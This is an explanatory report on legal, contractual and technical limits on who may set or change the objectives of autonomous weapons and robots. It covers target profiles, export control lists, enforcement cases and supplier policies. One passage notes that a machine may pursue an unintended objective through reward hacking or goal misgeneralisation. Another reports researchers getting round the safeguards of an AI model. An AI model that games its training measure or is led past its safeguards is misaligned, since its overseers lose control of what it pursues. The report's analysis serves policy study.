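# Access controls on who may set objectives for autonomous weapons and robots, and their limits

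## Who sets a weapon's objective, and at what stage

An autonomous weapon, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human action. Armed forces have had such weapons for decades. Perhaps the best-known example, according to the international lawyer Aurel Sari in *Target Selection by Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026), is the Phalanx, a radar-guided gun that shoots down missiles approaching a ship. The US Navy put it into service in 1980, and more than twenty other states have since adopted it. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), in its position paper *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026), reports that most autonomous weapons in use today have a similarly narrow job. They attack missiles, radars or warships, usually where there are no civilians, and an operator watches and can step in. The ICRC also warns that militaries are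 loosening these limits as they bring AI into targeting, develop swarms and widen the range of permitted targets.

*Is open robotics innovation a threat to international peace and security?* (Righetti and Boulanin, 2026) argues that any motivated person or group, not only an army, can now build a mobile weapon from public designs, free software and off-the-shelf parts. Governments, companies and armed forces have responded with access controls, which are legal, contractual or technical rules that limit who may set or change a machine's objective, or obtain the means to do so. No treaty sets such limits specifically for autonomous weapons, and a UN conference in November 2026 ended without a mandate to negotiate one. Jurist's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) attributes this outcome to US and Russian opposition.

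### A description in place of an aim point

A machine's objective is what someone has set it to achieve. For a weapon, that includes what it may attack, where and when.

Suppose a crew sets a small explosive drone to strike one type of armoured vehicle, inside a square marked on the map, between 14:00 and 16:00. These three conditions are the drone's objective. After launch, it attacks if its sensors register something that matches the vehicle type inside the square during those two hours. At launch, nobody knows whether such a vehicle will turn up, which one the drone will hit, or when.

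Richard Moyes's *Target profiles* (2020), a paper from the British weapons-policy non-profit Article 36, separates weapons that apply force to a "where and when" from weapons that apply it to a "what". A person who gives a direct command to fire, as with a rifle or an artillery shell, judges that the target is at a certain place at a certain moment and sends force there. A computer may help with aiming, but the weapon needs no description of the target. With the drone, the person supplies a description, and the sensors determine the place and moment.

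The description has to take a form that sensors can use, called a target profile. This is the sensor pattern that a weapon treats as a target, such as the shape of a type of vehicle, a heat or radar signature, a speed, or several of these together. A profile is always an approximation of what the user means, and often a rough one. Article 36 gives the example of landmines. A common anti-personnel mine explodes under any weight above about 10 kilograms, and many things other than soldiers weigh that much. Similarly, a commander who means to hit enemy armour with a weapon that homes on the heat of any vehicle engine will also hit lorries and buses if they share the road. Narrowing the profile reduces such mistakes, but the weapon then misses some real targets whose heat or outline is slightly off. The drone's encoded objective can therefore differ from the one its crew has in mind even when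 every part works as designed.

Definitions of autonomous weapons depend on this difference between describing a target and identifying a particular one. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer*, the US military classifies its weapons more by the operator's role in selecting and engaging targets than by how advanced the technology is. The Lieber Institute's *Target Selection by Machines* also treats selection without human intervention as the core of the definition. In a United Nations transcript from September 2026, the chair of the expert talks says a weapon fits the agreed description of an autonomous weapon if the people planning an attack name only a class of targets and leave the system to determine which members of it to attack. A weapon sent against a particular formation that the planners picked out themselves does not fit. The example drone fits the description,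 but it would not if the crew had sent it at three vehicles they had been watching at a crossroads.

Sari argues that people still take part in target selection. In Sari's view, a weapon that ran the whole process alone, from discovering possible targets to approving them, is unrealistic for now because it would need something close to the computing power and intelligence feeds of a headquarters. At present, a person chooses the category of target and the machine finds an instance of it. The Harpy, an Israeli munition that circles over an area looking for radars, already works this way. It compares the emissions it detects with a library of known hostile signatures and attacks a match without further human approval, but people chose the signatures and the area. This matters for access controls because a rule about who may set objectives needs one or more people to apply to.

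### Five stages, from training to flight

Several people, most of whom never meet, set the drone's objective over five stages: training the recognition model, writing the control software, planning the mission, activating the weapon, and adjusting its behaviour in flight.

The recognition model is the software that sorts camera images into "this type of vehicle" and everything else. Kolja Brockmann of SIPRI, a peace research institute in Stockholm, divides building a model into four steps: defining its goals, gathering and preparing data, choosing the learning method, and training. The data determine much of the model's purpose. Brockmann observes that as people label, trim and sort images, the dataset comes to reflect what they want the finished model to do. For the drone, someone has to decide whether the ambulance version of the same armoured vehicle counts as a match, and that person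 may be a contractor who labels pictures and has never seen a mission plan.

A restriction at this stage could keep a would-be user from obtaining the labelled military images or the finished model. It would do little to limit access to the basic learning algorithms, which researchers share freely, or to stop someone from collecting and labelling their own pictures. It is also hard to apply to open-weight AI models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and modify. Righetti and Boulanin cite reports that both the US and the Chinese military use Llama, a family of open-weight models that Meta released.

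A recognition model can attack only through control software, which connects its output to the drone's flight and explosive charge. The programmers who write this software decide how sure a match must be before it counts, whether the drone turns back at the edge of the square, and whether the crew can call it off. These decisions look technical but are partly about the objective. For example, a laxer standard for a match means more hits on both the intended vehicles and others, whatever the mission planner later enters.

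Those programmers may work for an arms manufacturer, or they may have written their code for hobbyists. Ukrainian drone makers build attack drones on Betaflight, a free flight-control program, and a military version of ROS, a widely used set of open robotics software, supports the development of military robots. Righetti and Boulanin cite both as examples of repurposing, which means adapting a system made for one use to another, such as arming a camera drone. Repurposing is possible because so much of robotics is dual-use, meaning it has both civilian and military uses. Suppliers can make it harder by vetting customers, leaving out functions, building in geographical limits or protection against tampering, or forbidding certain uses by contract, as the robot maker Boston Dynamics forbids arming its general-purpose robots. Such measures could stop a buyer who wants a finished product and lacks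 the skill to alter it, but they are less likely to stop a team that already has the source code and can modify it.

During mission planning, a commander's staff set the square and the two times, choose the vehicle type from those the model can recognise, and decide how many strikes the weapon may make. In a large alliance, many people shape these choices. Sari describes how NATO narrows its pool of targets. The North Atlantic Council, its political body, approves the sets of targets that may enter the process, staff then check the intelligence and the law, and some objects go on a no-strike list. An armed group with one drone and a laptop may do all its planning in a few minutes.

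How narrowly the planners define the objective also affects whether anyone can judge the attack in advance. The crew cannot know which vehicle the drone will find, so in the ICRC's reading of the law the commander must be satisfied that every strike the drone could make would be lawful, across the whole square and for the full two hours. That is feasible for empty ground but probably not for a district with a market. The GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025) proposed that states limit the same variables, namely the types of target, the duration, the area and the number of engagements. Government experts at the UN produced this draft, which a final report replaced in September 2026. An access control at the planning stage would specify who may enter those values. It could prevent a junior crew from enlarging the square on its own authority, but it would not restrain the armed group, which has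 no superior headquarters to refuse permission.

Then someone activates the drone. This may be a soldier who had no part in the training, the programming or the plan, but whose single action puts all of those choices into effect. Lawyers disagree about how much of the legal assessment must be complete at that moment. The ICRC holds that all of it must be, because the attack begins at activation and no human acts afterwards. Sari thinks this is not quite right. The law requires an attacker to do everything feasible to verify that a target is a military objective, and Sari reads that duty as applying to the actual object the weapon strikes. When the drone is activated at 14:00, there may be no such object yet. If the ICRC is correct, a lock on activation protects the last legal judgement. On Sari's reading, part of that judgement remains to be made while the drone is in the air, so the lock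 protects less of it. On either reading, a control at this stage could stop a thief, an enemy who captures the drone, or a crew acting without orders, but not an authorised crew with a bad plan.

The objective can change in flight in three ways: an operator with a radio link may send new instructions, an intruder may do the same, or the software may alter its own behaviour. The ICRC lists hacking and spoofing (feeding a system false signals) among the dangers of using these weapons in war. If the drone flies round a hill, or goes for the nearer of two matching vehicles, it is still carrying out the objective the crew set. If at 15:50 it begins to accept lorries as targets because no armoured vehicle has appeared, its objective has changed.

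The experts' 2025 draft similarly said that states should ensure that a system cannot significantly modify its mission parameters without human intervention, including by learning while in use. According to the United Nations transcript of the September 2026 session, Turkey said it reads the final text as allowing autonomous functions, such as navigation and self-protection, within limits a human has already authorised. Article 36 goes further in a companion policy note, proposing a ban on any weapon whose target profile changes after activation without a commander's approval.

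Controls on who may send instructions could stop an intruder, or a colleague without the right authority, from changing a machine's objective. They can't prevent changes that don't come from an instruction, or correct an unintended objective the machine acquired in training. Training can produce such an objective through reward hacking, where the machine scores well on the training measure without doing what the measure stood for, or through goal misgeneralisation, where it competently pursues a different goal once conditions differ from training.

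### Rules about persons, items and uses

Restrictions at any of these stages can apply to persons, items or uses. A rule about persons governs who may do something, such as a rule that only a particular officer may enlarge the square. A rule about items governs what people may obtain, such as the labelled images or the trained model. A rule about uses governs what a thing may be used for, as when a supplier sells a camera drone on condition that nobody arms it.

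Actual regimes mix controls on items, uses and persons. Export controls start with listed goods, software and technology, which need a government licence to go abroad, but Brockmann of SIPRI explains that they can also cover unlisted items because of the end use or the end user. A usage policy is a developer's or supplier's contractual terms on what its product may be used for and by whom, so it covers uses and persons. Military command authority mostly concerns persons.

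These forms of rule also fail in different circumstances. A rule about persons needs an organisation that can enforce it, and a rule about items stops working once the item is free to download. A rule about uses works only if someone can find out what the use is. A licensing office or a software company has most influence over training and control software, when the purpose is hardest to see. A model that distinguishes vehicle types could be meant for counting traffic. The square and the two times leave little doubt about the purpose, but by that stage the people who can see them are mostly the ones planning the strike.

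### Five positions and three disputes

There are five positions on where to intervene. Supporters of state licensing want governments to control the trade in models, software and components to keep them from unsuitable buyers. Others look to developers and suppliers, who know their products best and can restrict them by contract and by design. A military approach lets only designated commanders set objectives and backs their authority with technical locks. A fourth position opposes all three and holds that code should stay open and the law should regulate conduct, not public knowledge. The fifth, held by the ICRC, is to limit the machine itself, whoever commands it. The ICRC calls for a ban on autonomous weapons that are unpredictable or that target people, and for strict limits on the rest.

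These positions differ on three points. The first is whether public code and open-weight models defeat the restrictions. Defenders of openness say they largely do, and if so, licensing and supplier terms are the most vulnerable. The second is whether anyone can tell a weapons project from a civilian one early enough to act, which matters most for rules about uses. The third is whether a machine keeps to the objective it was given. Every access control depends on this, because there is little point in restricting who instructs a weapon if it then pursues something else. Doubt about this is one of the main reasons for limiting the machine itself.

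## The case for state licensing and export controls

Governments already license the arms trade, so this approach does not need a new treaty or institution. In most arms-producing countries, a manufacturer needs official permission to ship a missile abroad or to email its drawings there. Supporters want officials to use the same power over the software, data and trained models that determine what an autonomous weapon attacks. The main attraction is that a licensing officer can refuse a buyer before any weapon exists, whereas a lock on activation helps only after somebody has built one.

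The argument for licensing and export controls is that they can make capable autonomous weapons harder and more expensive to build, even if they don't stop everyone. A hobbyist can get a cheap drone to follow a moving car. It is much harder to build one that finds a particular type of armoured vehicle at the edge of a wood, at dusk, while the enemy jams its radio. That takes good military images, a lot of testing and engineers who have done similar work. An armed group that cannot get these may still build a weapon, but it will probably take longer to build and work less well.

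Missile programmes provide some evidence for this. Héau and Brockmann (2024), in *Intangible Transfers of Technology and Software*, report that the need for specialised design and testing software, such as programs for analysing hypersonic wind-tunnel tests, still hinders states trying to start a missile programme. They also stress the know-how that people acquire through apprenticeship and practice and cannot get from books alone. Drones are a harder case for licensing because hobbyists write much of the world's drone software.

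### What the control lists cover

Many of the relevant rules come from the Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of 42 states that coordinates export controls on conventional arms and dual-use goods. Its members agree on a munitions list and a dual-use list, and each government writes the entries into its own law and makes its own licensing decisions. The UK government (2025), for instance, marks the Wassenaar entries in its control list with a "W". States outside the group can use the entries too, and the Wassenaar Arrangement's *Control Lists* page includes a separate copy of the munitions list to help them.

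Autonomous weapons come under general entries for military hardware. In the Wassenaar Arrangement's *Munitions List* (2022), entry ML10 covers unmanned aircraft, "autonomous programmable vehicles" and the equipment to command or control them, if they are specially designed or modified for military use. ML17 covers military robots, but the members define a robot as a programmable mechanism that can position parts or tools in three dimensions. That definition fits the mechanical arm on a bomb-disposal vehicle better than a four-legged machine with a rifle on its back, which an exporter would more likely look for under military vehicles.

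ML21 and ML22 matter most for a machine's objective, because they cover software and technology. ML21 includes software specially designed or modified to develop, produce, operate or maintain anything else on the munitions list. It also includes software for military command and control, such as a planning program in which staff enter the drone's square on the map and its two times. Another part of ML21 covers software that enables unlisted equipment to perform the military functions of listed equipment. A program that makes an ordinary camera drone search for armoured vehicles and dive at them would plausibly need a licence under this clause, even if anyone can buy the drone in a shop.

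"Technology" in ML22 means information in the form of technical data or technical assistance. Technical data includes blueprints, formulae, models and manuals. Technical assistance includes training, instruction and consulting, so an engineer who explains over a video call how to tune a weapon's seeker may be exporting technology without sending a file.

The United States has its own munitions list, which names some items explicitly. According to a published copy of the *Code of Federal Regulations*, exporters of those items do not have to determine whether they are "specially designed". In 2024, the list's aircraft category named flight control systems for unmanned aircraft with a "swarming capability", meaning aircraft that interact to avoid collisions and stay together or, if armed, to coordinate their targeting. An explicit entry like this reduces disputes about what is controlled, but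 it can also cover civilian work. For example, software that keeps a group of survey drones together could meet the first half of the description.

One country can amend its list fairly quickly. The US Department of State's *International Traffic in Arms Regulations* (2025), for example, made targeted revisions to the US list through a final rule that August. The Wassenaar members need consensus to amend theirs. SIPRI reports that Russia vetoed several proposed additions, and that a growing number of states and the EU then adopted the proposed controls without waiting for agreement. This keeps the lists current, but it also creates differences between countries that a buyer can exploit by shopping around.

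### Two tests, an exemption and a catch-all

An exporter who wants to know whether a piece of software or information needs a licence usually faces one of two tests.

The general part of ML21 covers software that is "specially designed or modified" for a listed item. According to Brockmann of SIPRI, software can meet this test by enabling a specific function or technical parameter in the item. Code that lets a guided munition lock on to a vehicle is a fairly clear example. Code that compresses the munition's video is a weaker one, because it could have come from any camera. Some states read the test more strictly than others, so the same program may need a licence in one country but not in another.

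ML22 covers technology only if it is "required", which the Wassenaar Arrangement defines narrowly as the portion of the technology that is "peculiarly responsible" for the controlled performance or function. In a manual for the example drone, the chapter on making the camera recognise armour through smoke would probably meet this definition, but the chapter on charging the battery would not. Under a note to ML22, required technology remains controlled even if it also has a civilian application, such as helping a firm build rescue drones.

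ML22 then exempts information "in the public domain", along with basic scientific research and the minimum information needed for a patent application. Here "in the public domain" means that people can obtain the technology or software without restrictions on passing it on, even if it is copyrighted. A copyrighted flight-control program that anyone may download and share is therefore exempt. Software on general retail sale is usually exempt as well. The public-domain exemption protects research and publishing, and it spares officials from licensing things that a refused buyer could easily download. But it also leaves the most widely available parts of an autonomous weapon outside the licensing system.

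Catch-all controls extend export law to unlisted items. According to Brockmann, they generally apply when the end use is in nuclear, chemical or biological weapons or their delivery systems, or when it is military and the destination is under a United Nations arms embargo. For missile technology, Héau and Brockmann write that the licensing requirement arises either when the government informs the exporter of the danger or when the exporter already knows of it and has to notify the government. Officials can rarely anticipate an electronic transfer, so in practice they depend on their intelligence services.

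These conditions leave a large gap for conventional autonomous weapons. The general catch-all does not cover an unlisted vehicle detector exported to the army of a country under no embargo, even if that army's conduct is doubtful. Some national rules go further. The United States, for example, has a special control on military-intelligence users from a set of countries that includes Russia and China. Brockmann suggests that states extend their military end-use controls to more high-risk destinations and users.

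### An algorithm, a set of images and a trained detector

The tests are easier to judge when applied to specific items. Suppose a foreign company that wants to build the example drone asks suppliers for a general learning algorithm, a set of labelled images of military vehicles, and a finished detector.

The algorithm, a procedure for adjusting a model until its answers match the training examples, is the easiest to classify. It works equally well on traffic signs, tumours and tanks. Brockmann concludes that basic algorithms would in most cases fail the "required" test, even if the finished model that used them would need a licence. Most are also public, so the public-domain exemption would apply too. A supplier might still need a licence under a catch-all control, for instance after learning that the buyer makes missiles for a nuclear programme.

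Whether images count as "required" technology depends largely on who prepared them and why. An arms manufacturer might commission 40,000 thermal images of one type of armoured vehicle for a particular seeker, taken from above at several distances, with the ambulance version marked as a vehicle to avoid. There is a good argument that these images are "required", because they help produce exactly the ability that makes the seeker a weapon component. According to Brockmann, many arms producers collect and label their own data or pay someone to build a private set, which makes the military purpose easier to establish. The argument is much weaker for a general collection of vehicle photographs that a company also sells to game studios and insurers, even if it contains a few thousand tanks.

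Another munitions entry may apply to the images. ML17 covers a "library", meaning a collection of technical information that a system can refer to in order to improve its performance, if the library is specially designed or modified for military use with listed equipment. The Harpy's stored radar signatures fit this definition well because the Harpy consults them in flight. A training set is a more doubtful fit, because the example drone carries only the model that the images helped to train, while the images stay on a server. A government could settle the question by publishing its interpretation.

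The trained detector is the easiest case if it is already part of a weapon. It is then software designed or modified to operate listed equipment, which ML21 describes. Starting from a free, general-purpose model makes little difference. Engineers who train that model further on armoured vehicles and connect it to the seeker have modified it, so their version can need a licence while the original remains exempt. If the weapon is a converted camera drone, the clause on enabling unlisted equipment may apply instead.

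A general vehicle detector that an arms company buys off the shelf is harder to regulate. It may work well enough in a weapon with little alteration, even though nobody designed it for that. Brockmann accepts that export controls cannot cover every widely applicable dataset and model without seriously disrupting AI development and ordinary trade. Licensing is therefore strongest for components already built or adapted for military use. Supporters accept this limit because buyers also find these components the hardest to replace. How long that remains true depends on how good general-purpose models become.

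More basically, governments have not agreed which military uses of AI justify refusing an export license. For chemical weapons, treaties define what a licensing officer should prevent. For conventional arms, officers can consult the 2013 Arms Trade Treaty and the laws of war, but neither specifies which kinds of autonomy make a weapon too dangerous to export. Brockmann proposes that states name the uses that should trigger controls, possibly including integration into fully autonomous weapons, and add parameters to the control lists to make data and models easier to classify.

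### What investigators have caught

Export controls on emails, passwords and conversations may be more enforceable than they sound. Héau and Brockmann gathered 22 cases of violations or risks involving missile-related software and knowledge, and examined four of the cases in detail. The 22 cases involved four exporting and 24 importing states.

The case closest to drone software is that of Jonathan Yet Wing Soong, whose job at a US non-profit research association included selling software licences and screening customers for compliance with export law. In 2017, Beihang University in Beijing approached him about a program that uses flight-test data to model how an aircraft behaves. The university was on the Entity List, a US government list of foreign organisations and people subject to special licence requirements, because of its ties to Chinese missile and drone programmes. Soong knew this,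 and also knew that the software itself needed an export licence. The sale went through an intermediary company, and Soong arranged for the university to receive the passcodes. A US court sentenced him to 20 months in prison and ordered restitution of about $169,000.

In another case, carelessness was enough to bring a penalty. US authorities alleged that 3D Systems, a maker of 3D printers, had broken export rules 151 times between 2012 and 2019. Staff emailed design files for aerospace parts to a subsidiary in China to get price quotes, and the email system copied the files to a backup server in Germany. Two employees in the United States who were foreign citizens also had access to controlled data. US law treats this as a "deemed export", because showing controlled technology to a foreigner in the United States counts as sending it to that person's country. The company agreed to pay up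 to $27 million and to rebuild its compliance system. Investigators found no intention to help a missile programme. They first learned of the problem when a customer of the subsidiary came forward and a federal agent made an outreach visit.

In January 2015, Norway expelled Hamid Reza Karimi, a professor at the University of Agder, and a Chinese doctoral student he supervised over their research on the control of hypersonic aircraft. A district court overturned the expulsions on the ground that the research was basic science. An appeal court then ruled against Karimi, finding that the research had a specific military application and that doctoral work draws on expertise beyond what is public. It considered the collaboration, not the published articles, to be the unlawful transfer. This limits the public-domain exemption in a way that could matter for AI. Months of help in getting a target-recognition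 method to work may need a licence even if the paper describing it is public.

In the remaining case, nobody had broken the law. In 2021, the US committee that screens foreign investment asked an investment firm with a Ukrainian-born owner to sell its stake in Firefly, a rocket maker, apparently because rocket technology might reach Russia. The firm sold its shares the following year. Governments can act when a buyer tries to acquire a whole company instead of its products, but they need a power other than export control.

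These cases show that the law can punish intangible transfers, but they are weak evidence of how often it succeeds, because they exclude transfers that nobody noticed. Most of the publicly documented cases are American, partly because US rules are broader and US agencies publicise their prosecutions. All four cases also concern missiles, rockets or aircraft. In a comparable case over a target-recognition model, prosecutors would have to show what the model was for, which is usually harder than showing what a rocket part is for.

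### The withdrawal of two AI models in June 2026

In June 2026 the US government used export controls to take two AI models out of service within hours. Neither model is a weapon, and the government was worried about cyberattacks, but the episode is a good test of how quickly a state can cut off access to AI and of the limits of that power.

The AI company Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which share an underlying model, on June 9. Fable was for general use and had strong safeguards, while Mythos had fewer safeguards and went to a small number of trusted partners for defensive security work. On June 12, the Commerce Department ordered the company to stop all access by foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States. The order extended to the company's own foreign employees, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to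 Fable 5* (2026). Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality in real time, so it shut off both models for everyone.

The order followed a report by Amazon researchers who had found a way round Fable's safeguards. The government and Anthropic disagreed about how serious this was. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) presents the government's position through David Sacks, a former White House official, who said the method could make a cyber weapon work and that Anthropic had refused to fix the flaw or withdraw the model. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes the method as narrow and reports that several weaker models found the same software flaws. The company then trained a new filter that blocks the method in over 99% of cases. On June 26 the government let a set of US organisations use Mythos again, and on June 30 it lifted the controls. Both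 models were back on July 1. *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) calls the outcome a "fragile truce".

Commerce acted through an "is informed" letter, which requires one company to get a licence for a particular export. The department can send one without first consulting the public or amending a list. Just Security notes that such letters are an established tool, but that none had been this broad. Officials had earlier used them to block sales of advanced chips to China. Rozenshtein describes the June order as the first use of export controls to restrict access to an AI model.

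It is doubtful whether the law allowed this. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* explains that a deemed export requires a "release" of technology or source code. Someone who uses a hosted model sends questions to the company's computers and gets answers, but never sees the model's weights, or trained parameters. The Commerce Department had previously treated cloud computing as a service outside these rules. The department might reply that a user can train a copy of a model on its answers to a vast number of questions. But under US law, giving a foreigner in the country the machine-readable version of a program is not a deemed export, even though a skilled engineer can sometimes reconstruct the source code from it. A June 23 lawsuit challenged the order on similar grounds. In January, the House of Representatives had passed a bill to extend export law to remote access, which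 Rozenshtein takes as a sign that existing law did not clearly cover it.

The government could not have recalled published weights this way. Anthropic could turn off Fable and Mythos because they ran on computers it controlled, but published weights are files on other people's machines. A letter to the developer might stop downloads from its own site but would not affect existing copies. *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026) makes the same point about the developer's loss of control. The law would also have been less favourable to the government, since US export rules exempt published software. *The Open-Weight Paradox* explains that even the Biden administration's rule of January 2025, which put some model weights on the control list, left out publicly released ones. The Trump administration rescinded that rule in May 2025.

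Transformer's *Mythos and Fable can make us all safer*, an opinion piece against the June order, argues that an export control works only on something that exists in one place. It notes that two Chinese companies released capable open-weight models around the time of the ban. It concedes that a control can still provide "friction and time". That is most of what supporters of licensing hope for.

A weapon's detector is more like published weights than like Fable. The example drone has to carry its model on board because the enemy may jam the radio link. Once the exporter has delivered the drone, the buyer has a working copy that nobody can switch off by sending a letter. An official therefore has to get the licence for such a system right when signing it, unless the manufacturer has built in a way to control the system later.

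Hosted models can also reveal controlled information without anyone exporting the model itself. A user abroad might ask for missile guidance code, and Just Security argues that today's leading models can probably produce technical information that arms-export law restricts. Commerce could in theory treat each such answer as an export. Its June letter instead covered the models as a whole, which was simpler but cut off many people who had not asked for restricted information.

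The episode also affected other developers. On June 26, OpenAI limited the first release of its GPT-5.6 model to a small group of partners at the government's request, and it received approval for a broad launch in early July. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026) argues that the threat of further export orders has made a nominally voluntary review compulsory. The Center, an advocacy group sharply critical of the administration, does not oppose the power itself. It wants Congress to consider a temporary power to restrict dangerous models, with disclosure and court review, because it worries that a president who decides in secret could favour friends and punish enemies. In October, Conner's *The Many Open Questions* (2026) noted that the government had still not published the framework, so outsiders could not tell which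 models it covered.

Supporters of state licensing for autonomous weapons software should take seriously the risk that an official who can stop dangerous sales can also stop legitimate ones for bad reasons. A company can hardly contest a refusal without knowing the standard. Published criteria and a right of appeal would slow the process, but they would also make it harder to use weapons controls in unrelated disputes.

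### Licences for people

Export controls already distinguish between people, but mostly by nationality, location and affiliation. They do not depend on whether someone is competent or authorised to set a weapon's objective. A citizen who works in their own country for a domestic arms company may never need an export licence. The rules also do not restrain the exporting state's own forces, which are often the company's main customer.

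A licence to set objectives would name a person, state which targets, areas and periods that person may enter into a machine, and allow an authority to withdraw the permission after misuse. Ordinary licences for civilian drone users instead certify that the holder knows how to fly safely. In the United States, for example, a person who flies a small drone for business needs a remote pilot certificate, which involves a test on airspace rules, weather and safe operation. The certificate gives no right to arm the drone, which a separate 2018 federal law forbids without permission from the aviation authority.

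Legislators who worry about armed robots have tended to focus on the machines themselves. A bill introduced in Massachusetts in 2023, for example, proposed to ban the making, sale and use of robots with mounted weapons, with exceptions that included military contractors. A ban like this is easier to enforce than a licence for objectives, since a police officer can see a gun on a robot but not what its software will treat as a target. But it does not restrict who may instruct the exempt robots.

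Personal licences would suit organisations that have something to lose, such as police forces or private security companies. An armed group would not apply for one. Within armed forces, a civilian licence would fit poorly with the chain of command, which already determines who may order an attack.

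## The case for restrictions set by developers and suppliers

An export licence has little effect once the buyer has the goods. The supplier often keeps some control over them for longer, because many machines depend on software updates, an online account or a satellite link for years after the sale. Supporters of supplier restrictions want companies to use this control, along with their contracts, to keep their products out of weapons or away from certain users.

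The people who build a product usually know its weaknesses better than any official. The engineers who trained the example drone's vehicle detector may know that it mistakes a certain type of fire engine for an armoured vehicle at dusk, or that nobody has tried it in snow. The company can write these limits into the terms of sale before anyone relies on the detector. It can change those terms in a week, while a new Wassenaar entry needs every member's agreement. A contract can also cover customers that export law mostly doesn't, such as a domestic buyer or the company's own government.

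A supplier's options after a breach depend on what it still controls. A company that hosts an AI model can close accounts. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) reports that the company disrupted attempts to misuse its Claude models, including for conventional weapons development. A robot maker can withhold updates, but the robot will keep working on its old software. The developer of a detector that runs entirely on board a drone may only be able to sue.

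### Weapons clauses in software licences

Developers of free software usually have no customer list and no accounts to close, so the licence is their main means of control. A licence lets people copy and use code on certain conditions, and a weapons clause adds the condition that nobody may use the code in a weapon. People who break the conditions can lose their permission, and may infringe copyright if they keep copying the code.

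Lin and Moon (2021), in *Can Open Source Licenses Help Regulate Lethal Autonomous Weapons?*, asked whether such a clause could realistically make an autonomous weapon harder to assemble. For evidence, they looked at how programmers had received three licences that forbid various uses on ethical grounds. The Do No Harm License of 2017 never reached a stable version. Only small projects adopted the Anti-996 License of 2019, which began as a protest against 72-hour working weeks in China's technology industry. The Hippocratic License, also from 2019 and concerned with human rights, had about 20 listed projects.

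Lin and Moon concluded that a weapons clause would need clear, specific wording from lawyers, confirmation from a credible source that it is enforceable, and broad support among open-source programmers. They thought the first two were achievable but doubted the third, because many programmers want their movement to stay politically neutral. The widely used Open Source Definition reflects this neutrality. It does not allow a licence to exclude any field of use, so a project that adds a weapons clause no longer counts as open source, and companies that accept only open-source components may drop it.

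Open-source licences are more enforceable than Lin and Moon suggested when they wrote that no court had yet ruled on a claim that someone violated one. In *Jacobsen v. Katzer*, a 2008 dispute over model-railway software, a US appeals court held that breaking the conditions of such a licence can infringe copyright. In 2024 the Paris Court of Appeal ordered the telecoms company Orange to pay damages for violating another open-source licence, the GNU General Public License. But these cases concerned conditions such as crediting authors and sharing code. It is less certain that a court would enforce a ban on military use, particularly against a government that may be immune from suit.

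Restrictions on use have spread from small volunteer projects to major AI models. Meta's licence for Llama, for example, bars military uses, although in November 2024 the company made an exception for US national security agencies and their contractors. Anyone who downloads Llama from Meta has to accept the terms, so Meta could set them without first persuading a community of programmers. Enforcing them was harder, and the Chinese military has reportedly used Llama. A weapons clause probably deters companies with assets and a reputation to protect, but it does little to stop an army or an armed group.

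### A range between open and closed

Righetti and Boulanin describe a range of options between publishing everything and publishing nothing for robotics researchers who want to limit misuse. For example, software that steers a drone by camera could help to inspect power lines or to carry out air strikes. A team that has written such software could publish the method and leave out the most problematic details. It could release the parts one at a time and watch for misuse, as OpenAI did with its language models from GPT-2 to GPT-4. It could publish a version that does less, or give the full code only to people who prove their identity and state what they want it for. Companies that synthesise genes commonly vet customers this way.

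The right choice depends on how likely misuse is and how much harm it would do. Righetti and Boulanin suggest that researchers can score both on a simple scale and combine the results. Somebody could hurt a patient with an open-source surgical robot, but drone flight software is riskier because people can misuse it more directly and on a larger scale. The maturity of the research also matters, because a theoretical paper takes a lot of work to turn into a weapon, whereas a tested and documented package may be nearly ready to use.

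Some advocates of these restrictions would like professional bodies, such as the IEEE Robotics and Automation Society, to sort research into risk levels modelled on laboratory biosafety levels. Low-risk work would need no screening, while people who wanted high-risk code might have to pass an identity check. Mainstream conferences and journals would refuse work on applications that crossed a red line.

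Righetti and Boulanin admit that agreeing on the red lines will be hard. Governments have discussed autonomous weapons at the UN since 2014 and still disagree about what should be off-limits. A laboratory or government could also use screening as a pretext for keeping research to itself, so Righetti and Boulanin want clear rules to prevent this. They think that closing research indiscriminately would be very damaging.

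Someone who wants a weapon can lie in an identity check and say they inspect power lines. The check still records who asked for the code and what reason they gave, and a false statement gives the developer grounds to end that person's access later.

### The robot makers' letter

In an open letter in October 2022, six robotics companies pledged not to arm their general-purpose robots or help others to do so, and to review customers' intended uses where possible. The signatories were Boston Dynamics, Agility Robotics, ANYbotics, Clearpath Robotics, Open Robotics and Unitree. They also called for regulation, but did not object to the existing technologies that governments use for defence and law enforcement.

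Boston Dynamics applies the pledge through its contract terms. According to Righetti and Boulanin, such terms give a supplier grounds to revoke access, deny software updates, sue, or blacklist a customer, and Boston Dynamics already takes such measures to some extent. If a security firm mounted a rifle on one of its four-legged robots, the company could refuse to service the machine or sell the firm another, but only if it found out, perhaps from a video or a repair request. These measures would have less effect on a firm that bought the robot second-hand and never asked for support.

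Righetti and Boulanin consider this kind of effort very narrow. The letter covers one class of machine and binds only the companies that signed. Ghost Robotics, a US competitor whose four-legged robot carried a rifle at an army trade show in 2021, did not sign. The letter probably makes it harder to get the signatories' help in arming their robots, which is useful, but a buyer who wants an armed robot can go elsewhere.

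### What AI companies forbid

An AI company may set different rules for different customers. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), Anthropic trains the commercial version of Claude to follow human values and intentions, runs safeguards that can detect harmful activity and sometimes intervene, and requires users to accept a usage policy. On Claude Gov, the version for national security users, the safeguards only record risk scores, which Anthropic cannot see.

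The usage policy for military customers was also looser. As of January 2026, it permitted offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence but prohibited lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. Anthropic could not see how the military used the model and had no technical means of enforcing either ban.

Other large developers have relaxed their rules on military work. OpenAI removed a general ban on military uses from its policy in January 2024, though it kept a ban on developing weapons. In February 2025 Google dropped a pledge not to build AI for weapons. In January 2026 the US defense secretary, Pete Hegseth, ordered officials to put an "any lawful use" clause into every contract for AI services. A supplier that accepts this clause has little room for its own weapons policy.

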